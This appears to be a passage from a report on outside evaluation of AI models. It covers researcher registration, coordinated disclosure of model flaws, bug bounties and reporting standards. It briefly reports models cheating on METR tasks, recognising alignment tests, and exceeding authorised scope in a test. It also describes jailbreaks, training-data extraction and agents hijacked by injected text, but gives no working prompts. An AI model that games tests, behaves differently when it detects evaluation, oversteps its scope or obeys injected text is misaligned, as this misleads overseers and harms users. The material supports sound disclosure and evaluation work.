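Registering researchers in advance could reduce this problem. Longpre and colleagues sketch a scheme in which researchers tell the company who they are, which account they will use, which forbidden topics they will study and when. If the company later flags the account, it checks whether a recognised institution supports the researcher, whether the requests match the plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. If it still has concerns, it can suspend the account but must give its reasons to the institution.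 An attacker could lie when registering but would also have to deceive the institution.

However, registration favours people backed by institutions. The artist who tested Midjourney, for example, might not have qualified. Registration also reveals what the researcher is looking for, so a company could quietly fix those answers before the study began. A university or non-profit could instead approve researchers and take responsibility if they misuse their accounts. Meta has shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way.

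People who never registered can use an independent appeal, which can reverse a company's decision to ban its critics. But they can appeal only after they have been suspended. Longpre and colleagues suggest a limit of about 30 days for the appeal, and the developer might replace the model in that time.

Each of the three methods suits a different purpose. Reviewing conduct is enough for the promise not to sue. Registration makes sense for topics where a single answer could do serious harm, such as biological weapons. For tests of bias or insults, a company could leave accounts open and rely on appeals to correct mistakes, because a wrongly exempted user would gain little. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off between better testing and more misuse still needs empirical study.

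### A suspension midway through a study

Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives instructions for self-harm more readily in Zulu than in English. She plans 2,000 requests, half in each language, and starts with the English ones. After 1,100 requests, the company suspends her account.

If the company offers no safe harbour, she has probably broken its terms, and her only remedy is an appeal with no fixed deadline. She could open a new account. The Copyright Office's reasoning suggests this wouldn't violate section 1201, but it may break the company's terms and count against her appeal. In the meantime, she has 1,000 answers in English and only 100 in Zulu. Even if none of those 100 answers gave instructions, the true rate in Zulu could be about 3%.

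If the company has adopted HackerOne's statement and lists the chatbot as open to testing, she has a good argument that it can't sue her. The protection covers only research that she reports, so she should report what she has found so far. She can also argue that the company shouldn't ban her for breaking terms it has waived for her research, but the statement doesn't expressly require the company to restore her account.

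Under the 2024 proposal, the company would compare her requests with the plan she registered. They match, her university confirms the study, and she has published nothing early, so the company should reinstate her. If it refuses, an independent reviewer decides within about 30 days. If she had not registered, the company could have suspended her immediately, and she would have had to show her good faith on appeal.

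Even a successful appeal may come too late if the company has updated the chatbot, because her later answers would come from a different model. She can limit the damage by mixing requests in the two languages from the start and saving each answer as it arrives. A suspension after 1,100 requests would then leave her with about 550 answers in each language, enough for a rough comparison.

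## Reporting flaws and withholding dangerous details

If the researcher finds that the chatbot does give self-harm instructions more readily in Zulu, she has to decide whom to tell and how much. Publishing her prompts immediately would warn the public, but it would also show people how to get the instructions before the company could respond. If she tells only the company, it may ignore her. Over about three decades, people in software security have developed a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed delay.

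### From private report to publication

Suppose a tester discovers that anyone can read other people's messages in a chat app. She sends the company a private report with the steps to reproduce the problem. The company acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and decides how urgent it is. It then writes and releases a fix. Finally, the company and the tester publish a description, often with a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so users can check whether their version has the flaw. If the company does nothing, the tester publishes anyway after the agreed period, usually 90 days.

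The deadline gives the company a reason to act. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly speeds up the release of fixes. When a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can inform them all and agree with them on one publication date. Otherwise, the first company to publish its fix might expose the other companies' customers.

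### What differs when the flaw is in a model

A software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the right steps, but a model may fail only occasionally. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, staff who try to reproduce a report and see nothing wrong can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the failure happens about once in a hundred attempts. Closely related models can also respond differently to the same request, and a flaw can disappear and return as the company retrains the model.

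A useful report has to include the number of attempts, how many failed and the model version. Organisers tried this kind of reporting with hundreds of testers at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024. The testers received a description of what the model was meant to do, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

Many flaws in models have no complete fix. Google suggested that a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks, and that fully preventing them may be infeasible. A company can block one prompt and find the next day that a slightly different one works. The usual 90-day deadline assumes that the company can finish the repair. The two sides could instead agree on a measurable target, for example that the reported method works in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. They would then publish when the company reaches the target or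 when the deadline passes, whichever comes first.

Finally, one flaw may affect several developers, because an attack that works on one model will often work on others. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that a tester could spend a day or more filling in forms to notify a dozen organisations. Testers may not know that they should notify other developers. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on AI security at Carnegie Mellon, says in the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who spots a problem in one model isn't checking every other company for the same weakness.

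### The ChatGPT data leak of 2023

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes a way to make gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, reproduce parts of its training data. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 examples for about $200. They discovered the flaw on 11 July 2023 and told OpenAI 50 days later, on 30 August. They then gave the company 90 days before publishing on 28 November.

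The researchers also shared their findings with the creators of each model they had studied, including OPT, Falcon, Mistral and LLaMA. The attack on ChatGPT was specific to that model and, as far as they knew, did not work on any other commercial model they had tested, so only OpenAI had to fix it before publication. The creators of the other models could use the findings in later versions but couldn't change copies that people had already downloaded.

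404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw and that the researchers now considered it safe to publish. When 404 Media tried the attack, ChatGPT refused. This suggests that OpenAI had blocked that attack, but it doesn't show that the model no longer held the data. The researchers' own summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, warned that testing only a model trained to behave well can hide its weaknesses.

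### Three proposals and a report form

The workshop of October 2024 at which Nicholas Carlini called the disclosure process improvised led to a more systematic plan. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Shayne Longpre and others published in 2025, makes three proposals:

1. Testers should use standard flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct, so that developers can reproduce flaws and rank them by urgency.
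2. Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, and should protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and bans.
3. Developers and others should build shared infrastructure that takes a report to every affected party.

Many of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool that puts the first and third proposals into practice. They released a demonstration version on 1 July 2026, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Testers first state on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the tool directs the tester to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material, because possessing it may be a crime.

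The six required fields are:

- an identifier for the reporter, who may stay anonymous
- the system with the flaw
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of harm or other impact
- the date and time

The main optional fields are:

- a session identifier, so that the developer can find its own logs
- steps to reproduce the flaw
- statistical evidence
- the people or organisations affected
- the location
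- the policy that the model broke
- supporting files
- whether the reporter has already published the flaw or plans to

The optional fields cover information that developers said they lacked. Developers need to know the exact version of the model to repair a flaw, and whether the tester used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name or leave such details to an open text box. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that the number of fields ranged from seven, on an OpenAI form, to 53. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports.

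Once the form is complete, the tester can send it to selected developers, coordinators and public databases. The CERT Coordination Center can then check whether other companies have the same flaw, inform them and issue a CVE number. But at the July launch, only a few organisations received reports directly, so testers had to send reports to the others by hand.

A shared system could also give attackers one place to find unfixed flaws. FLARE-AI reduces this danger by not storing reports centrally, and testers can download a finished report without sending it to anyone. But each additional organisation that receives a report could leak it. The tool's creators have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

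### Where a tester could send a flaw in 2026

In July 2023 many leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Klyman and colleagues found in early 2025 that the companies had kept this promise unevenly. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few did much to encourage safety research. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ran bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws, but these programs still covered only a narrow range of safety flaws.

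The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March mainly covers AI agents, including attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks someone else's agent. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through separate private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) made one of these programmes permanent. It pays for "universal" jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many biology questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes a similar programme that gives accepted participants free access to a model for testing. Google excludes jailbreaks from its main AI bounty and asks users to report them through the product itself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

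| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety bounty, March 2026 | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | None given in the announcement | Same basic rules as the security bounty |
| OpenAI biology bounty, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
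| OpenAI security bounty, November 2026 | Security holes in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | Has a route to publication |
| Anthropic model safety bounty, March 2026 | Universal jailbreaks that extract detailed biological information | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Google AI bounty, January 2026 | Security flaws and some kinds of abuse | $30,000 | Allowed after reasonable notice |

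The largest rewards are for conventional security flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical reward for serious flaws in November. In OpenAI's example, reporting a flaw that let someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click would earn $51,577, up from $6,500. Rewards for jailbreaks have also risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in August 2024, and OpenAI's biology reward doubled in July 2026.

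Higher rewards can also attract bad reports. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that the software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of unreliable reports, some written with AI. OpenAI now pays a 15% bonus for a demonstration that its engineers can reproduce. The bonus should help with security holes, but testers will find it harder to reproducibly demonstrate a flaw that appears only occasionally.

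The researcher with the Zulu results fits none of these programmes well. Anthropic's safety bounty is for biology. OpenAI's public safety bounty might accept her report, because it considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI could take specific steps to fix them. Google would probably send her to its feedback button. In 2024 it said it excluded jailbreaks partly because they usually affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. That reasoning works for someone who tricks a model into swearing, but not for someone who gets self-harm instructions, because those endanger the person who asked for them.

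Another gap in OpenAI's safety bounty is that it excludes text that hijacks other people's agents less than half the time. If a text hijacks one agent in ten and 1,000 agents read it, the attacker gets control of about 100. Such a threshold saves staff from chasing reports they can't reproduce, but OpenAI could accept less reliable attacks without that problem if it used statistical evidence.

### What the bounty agreements keep secret

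Google says "we buy bugs, not silence" and asks only for reasonable notice before a tester publishes. The biology bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic are much stricter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers, findings and communications from the programme's first round under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic lets participants say that its programme exists and that they are taking part, but almost nothing else. Anthropic itself may publish whatever they submit.

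The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep the prompts and test questions secret, but it doesn't justify hiding how many universal jailbreaks testers have found or how long companies took to respond. Each company could publish those numbers every few months without helping attackers much.

The agreements also work against the third proposal of the 2025 paper. A participant in Anthropic's programme who finds a jailbreak that also works on OpenAI's and Google's models can't tell either company without Anthropic's permission, even after Anthropic has fixed its own model. Anthropic could warn them itself, but Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. An exception for confidential warnings to other affected developers would solve this without making the jailbreak public.

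### Deciding which details to publish

Even without an agreement, a tester may want to withhold some details. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that makes three companies' models give detailed help with a biological weapon. The tester could disclose the jailbreak's existence, its success rate, the kind of safeguard it defeated, the exact prompts and the models' answers. For each detail, the tester can weigh how much it would help defenders and other researchers against how much it would help attackers.

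The success rate helps customers and governments understand the risk, and gives an attacker little information beyond which model to try. The prompts and answers would help an attacker far more. They would also help the three companies, but the evaluator can send them privately. Publishing a detail is most useful when the people who need it for defence are too numerous or too hard to identify to warn privately. For instance, if thousands of businesses have built products on a model that anyone can download, nobody has a complete list of them.

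| Approach | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | The details help defenders and researchers much more than attackers | The evaluator can't take the details back |
| Publish only aggregate scores | The overall result is useful, but the individual questions or answers would help attackers | Outsiders can't check the questions or the grading |
| Publish after a delay | The details will help attackers much less once developers have acted | If there is no complete fix, the danger may remain |
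| Brief governments privately | The details would help attackers a great deal, and officials can use them to protect people | The public can't tell whether anyone acted |

Full publication is appropriate for prompts that reveal racial bias in a hiring tool, because other researchers need them to repeat the study and few people could do harm with them. For a test of weapons knowledge, aggregate scores are better. They let readers compare models, but the developer also needs to see the transcripts privately, because it would struggle to fix anything from a score alone.

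Delaying publication worked well enough for the ChatGPT leak because OpenAI could block the known attack on its own servers. It works less well for a model that people have downloaded, since old copies stay vulnerable however long the evaluator waits. A long delay can also reduce the pressure on a developer to act, so the evaluator should set a deadline for disclosing at least that the flaw exists.

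A government may be able to reduce a danger that the developer can't. If a model explains how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, health officials could ask laboratory suppliers to watch for suspicious orders. But officials can withhold a finding, particularly if it would embarrass a company they want to support or describes a hacking method their own agencies could use. An evaluator may also need permission to brief officials, because terms in OpenAI's published contract excerpts would bar some disclosures even to regulators.

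These approaches work best together. In the example, the evaluator could send the full evidence to all three companies and the relevant government agencies on the first day. It could publish the success rates a few weeks later, describe the general weakness once the companies had reduced it, and keep the prompts and answers secret. But if the prompts were already circulating online, withholding them would do little to stop attackers and could leave other defenders uninformed.

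### Checking evidence that stays secret

The main objection to withholding is that other scientists can't check a withheld method, so they can't tell whether the evaluator asked ambiguous questions or graded harmless answers as dangerous. Klyman and colleagues make this complaint about developers, whose claims of safety rest on internal red-teaming that neither governments nor independent researchers can reproduce. A developer can also cite public safety to hide an embarrassing result, much as it can cite trade secrets when it redacts a report.

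If an evaluator reports that no jailbreak worked but doesn't say what it tried, readers can't tell whether the safeguard was strong or the test was weak. Failed prompts are usually less dangerous than successful ones, so the evaluator may be able to publish more of them, though some might work on another company's model.

Having a few cleared experts review the work would answer part of the objection. They could rerun some of the tests, regrade the answers and publish whether they agreed with the evaluator. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and background checks to let outsiders see sensitive material. Neither the evaluator nor the developer should choose the reviewers. Government clearance may exclude most foreign experts, and reviewers who disagree with the evaluator may be unable to explain why without revealing the secret.

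An evaluator can, without any reviewers, run the same method on a harmless subject and publish that version in full, so that other researchers can look for mistakes in the design and grading. It can also publish a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the withheld file. If the file later becomes public, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the evaluator hasn't altered it, but not that the findings were right.

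The evaluator should also set a date for reconsidering what it has withheld. After a year, for example, it could test whether the prompts still work on any widely used model, including those people have downloaded. If the prompts no longer work and reveal nothing else dangerous, it could publish them.

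## What a published result must state so that others can check it

An evaluator that keeps its most dangerous prompts secret can still publish enough for readers to judge its result. If a developer announces only that its model scored 40% on a test of biological weapons knowledge, readers can't tell whether to worry. Human experts might average 30% or 80%, the model might have refused half the questions, and the developer might have run the test ten times and published the lowest score.

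| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The claim under test | Readers take a score on one kind of task as proof of general safety or danger |
| Model version | Readers apply an early checkpoint's score to the stronger model on sale |
| Safeguards on or off | Readers mistake refusals for ignorance |
| Elicitation | Readers mistake a weak effort by the testers for a weak model |
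| Number of attempts | "No failures" could mean none in ten attempts or none in 10,000 |
| Scoring rule | Readers don't know whether the model got credit for guessing or cheating |
| Human baseline | Readers can't tell a novice's score from an expert's |
| Uncertainty | Readers treat a chance difference as a real one |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | Readers assume it behaves as well when nobody is testing it |
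| Failed runs and runs left out | Readers see only the results that suit the developer |
| Who reviewed the report and what they could change | Readers take the developer's wording for the evaluator's |

An evaluator can cover several of these items in a few lines. In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) stated that it was asking whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It reported that it had used the model for ten business days, had tested it on five tasks, and had not tried to check Anthropic's compliance with any threshold or assess the model's alignment. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. Readers therefore know that the summary is not a general safety verdict and that Anthropic may have influenced its wording.

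The number of attempts matters most when a model never fails. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised scope in 0% of cases in a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, had done so in 48%. If OpenAI had made 20 attempts with Astra, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. With 1,000 attempts, the upper bound would be about 0.3%. Readers also need to know whether Astra's safeguards were off, because safeguards left on could explain the difference.

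### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. They work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and the research centre GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** the danger that the test concerns, the scores that would indicate or rule out a worrying ability, and an example question.
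- **Construction and grading:** the number and type of questions, the origin of the answer key, and how the graders worked and how far they agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits.
- **Performance:** average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** the experts' scores, qualifications, time and incentives, or a reason for having no human comparison.
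- **Interpretation:** the developer's conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, expected progress over the next few months, the time staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting the criterion in full. For example, if it tested only an early version of the model, it gets half a point for saying so and a full point if it also estimates how the released version differs in ability. All the information has to be in the model report so that readers don't have to look elsewhere.

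Stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion is especially useful, because a developer that has already seen the results can usually find a reason not to be alarmed by them. In an invented example, a developer tells the British and American institutes beforehand that it will raise a model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions are met. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.

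STREAM lets developers show hazardous details to an independent body instead of publishing them, and include that body's statement about them in the report. The standard grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a bad test.

### How three reports compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The companies had published the reports before STREAM existed, so a low score doesn't mean a company ignored it.

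Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and specifying what results would have overturned the conclusion. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

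Leaving out details such as which version of a test was used could change what readers conclude. OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test in which each question has one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio later used a harder version, in which the model has to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure.

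Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model outscored them on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts because they took the harder version of the test. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving an example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall or planning.

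These results cover one kind of test in spring 2025. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, so their counts shouldn't be used to describe reports from late 2026.

### OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), published on 29 May, is mainly about agents. An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI wants evaluators to choose the harness according to what they intend to claim:

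- To estimate the most a model can do, they should use the strongest credible harness and budget.
- To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or a standard set for all of them.
- To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest credible attacker within a stated budget.

OpenAI cites a hacking test in which AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million tokens, so the higher score was a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost per success. If a model succeeds once in 50 attempts and each attempt costs $10, a success costs about $500, which a criminal group could easily afford.

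The playbook also asks evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, deliberate underperformance, and questions the model has seen before. In one of its examples, Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to the removal of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples. Reporting only the scores would have been more reassuring than the evidence justified.

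STREAM and OpenAI's playbook largely fill each other's gaps. STREAM covers human baselines, graders, statistical uncertainty and thresholds set in advance, which are missing from OpenAI's list of details to report. OpenAI's list covers cheating and awareness of being tested, which have no criterion in STREAM. Neither list requires evaluators to disclose who could edit or block their report, though METR did so for Opus 5.5. OpenAI also leaves open how to evaluate what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

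OpenAI has an interest in this advice because a stronger harness makes its models look more capable. In tests of dangerous abilities, though, the advice works against the company's interest, because a higher score suggests a more dangerous model.

### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring rule can matter. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the model's results. The formula for the curve is

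p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes people and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The number b describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but 27 minutes at 80%. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length raised to the power b, these figures make b about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third. On the same curve, the horizon at 95% success would be about two minutes.

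With such a shallow curve, a moderate change in success rates moves the horizon a long way. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds twice and fails three times without cheating, and it cheats in the other five attempts. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards the attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If b is again 0.58, the corresponding horizons are about 1.5, 8 and 68 hours.

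METR faced the same choice with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have solved some of these tasks honestly |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | No data remain for several informative long tasks |
| Success | Over 270 hours | – | The model gets credit for work it didn't do |

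The confidence intervals cover chance variation but not the choice of rule, so the estimate of 71 hours can lie far outside the interval around 11.3 hours. The upper end of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work, means that the remaining tasks put almost no upper limit on the estimate. It doesn't mean that the model might do such work.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust, because they depend so heavily on how it detects and treats cheating. Any cheating it missed would have counted as success, even under the strictest rule. METR also believes its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different rate from the same model. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

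Cheating had affected the result less for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's playbook, its horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when reviewers excluded successes gained by cheating. That is a factor of about two, compared with a factor of about 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Time horizons can be very uncertain even without much cheating. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) notes that METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails at something. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

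The human baseline affects all of these figures. If METR's human testers took twice as long as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. A uniform error like this wouldn't invalidate METR's comparisons between models, but it would make statements about how much human work a model can do inaccurate. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people.

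### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026 the ARC Prize foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both results on the same day.

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The two best scores also came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the Provider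 Adapter, so the harness mattered much more than the reasoning setting.

The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The Provider Adapter score better shows what a determined user could achieve, since any developer can use the same features, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If the games had tested a dangerous ability, the Provider Adapter score would have mattered more for safety.

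Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own coverage had made this mistake. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Sol would also have done better with OpenAI's preferred settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which OpenAI published five weeks before Astra's launch, showed how much two of those settings helped.

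### Twenty tests and one good result

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests on a dangerous model, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it. The chance that at least one test clears it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will think that a dangerous model had a 5% chance of passing, rather than about 64%.

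Tests of the same model often succeed or fail together, which would make the chance lower than 64%. But five yes-or-no choices about prompts, tools, scoring and excluded runs give the developer 32 versions of a single test, so it doesn't need 20 different tests.

Published scores can also change without explanation. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI had altered figures in its launch post after publication. According to TNW, Astra's rate of false statements went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, a figure that reflected a reasoning level customers couldn't buy. Some edits helped Anthropic's models, and OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI said that scores routinely shift in the last hours before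 a launch. He suggested that companies say what they changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would take almost no effort.

There are four main remedies for selective reporting:

| Remedy | What it prevents or reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Registering tests in advance | Changing the test, scoring or threshold after seeing the results | A badly chosen test |
| Reporting every run | Hiding unfavourable results | Runs that the developer never disclosed |
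| Outside replication | Mistakes and results that depend on one team's set-up | Flaws in the test that both teams share |
| Releasing transcripts | Cheating, refusals and doubtful grading | Runs missing from the release |

Registering a test plan works best if the developer files it with an outsider. Otherwise the developer could write several plans and later show only the one that worked. If it plans 20 tests and will treat any pass as reassuring, it can require stronger evidence from each. Reducing each test's chance of a false favourable result to 0.25% brings the overall chance down to about 5%. The developer can still change the plan if something unexpected happens, as long as it discloses the change.

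Much like a registered plan, METR's standard rule on cheating stopped METR from choosing whichever time horizon it liked, but the rule couldn't make 11.3 hours a reliable measurement. METR also published the alternative time horizons, which showed readers that the measurement was unreliable. ARC Prize likewise published 12 scores for Astra, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9%, one for each combination of harness and reasoning setting.

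Replication can be expensive. Astra's Standard run at maximum reasoning cost about $26,000. Transcripts let outsiders apply their own scoring rule without running the model again, though there may be too many to read. Registering plans and listing every run are cheap enough to do for all important tests. Replication and independent review of transcripts make the most sense for results that could decide whether a developer releases a model.

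### How a careful finding becomes a bad headline

Complete reporting doesn't help people who see only a chart or headline. In its notes on scientific communication, METR (2025) describes how it presented a study in which experienced software developers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. METR considered leading with a different finding, that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. The evidence for that finding was stronger, and METR thought it more likely to hold in other settings.

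The slowdown was a real result, and many METR researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly. If they were wrong, playing down the slowdown would have spread their error. METR therefore put the slowdown in the title of its main chart. Because it expected many people to see the chart without the paper, it also added as much context there as it could, including the developers' experience and the size of their projects.

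Many readers took METR's time-horizon result, which covered software tasks that a computer can score automatically, as a claim about all tasks. METR had discussed the limits at length in the paper but wished it had been clearer about them in the blog post. The misunderstanding persisted. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus describes people panicking over Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour time horizon, although the figure applied only to software tasks and a 50% success rate.

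Criticism can lose its qualifications in the same way. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that METR's data included only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. The Decoder, linking to a critique of METR's method, wrote that the whole test "only covers 14 samples", although METR's suite has more than 100 tasks.

Evaluators can make misleading summaries of their results less common by writing a short summary themselves that includes the main limitation. For example, "GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR to measure its time horizon" is much more accurate than "GPT-5.6 Sol can do 11 hours of work" and almost as short.

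### What full reporting costs

McCaslin and colleagues included a three-page template to limit the work of reporting, and they found that a few sentences are enough for many criteria. Collecting the information can take much longer. In their invented example of a human baseline, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for a test that lasts up to eight hours, which would cost up to $24,000 before bonuses. A team with two weeks to test a model would also have less time for elicitation if it ran a baseline.

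Publishing the details of a test can also make it less reliable. *How to game the METR plot* warns that the topics of METR's 14 mid-length tasks are public, so a developer could train its model on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. But outsiders could count those tasks only because METR publishes its data. Evaluators can reduce this risk by releasing one example and keeping the other questions private. Full transcripts are riskier to publish because they reveal the tasks, and later models could learn from them what a test looks like.

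Publishing some details would help attackers directly. According to OpenAI's playbook, AISI found a universal jailbreak when it tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, and used Codex to build a harness that applied the jailbreak automatically throughout a conversation. Anyone who obtained the harness could try the same attack with little effort.

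## Why developers differ in what they publish

STREAM and OpenAI's playbook are voluntary, and developers publish very different amounts about their tests. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) records many of these differences. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies and chose one flagship model for each.

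### What eight developers had published by June 2026

The table covers eight of the nine. The ninth, the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, had published no tests of dangerous abilities for its model.

| Developer and model | Published tests of dangerous abilities or behaviour | Outside testers before release | An unfavourable result it published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, scheming, manipulation | AISI | Higher risk of misalignment than for models before Mythos Preview, though still "very low" |
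| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, scheming | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular | "Slightly more misaligned" than earlier models |
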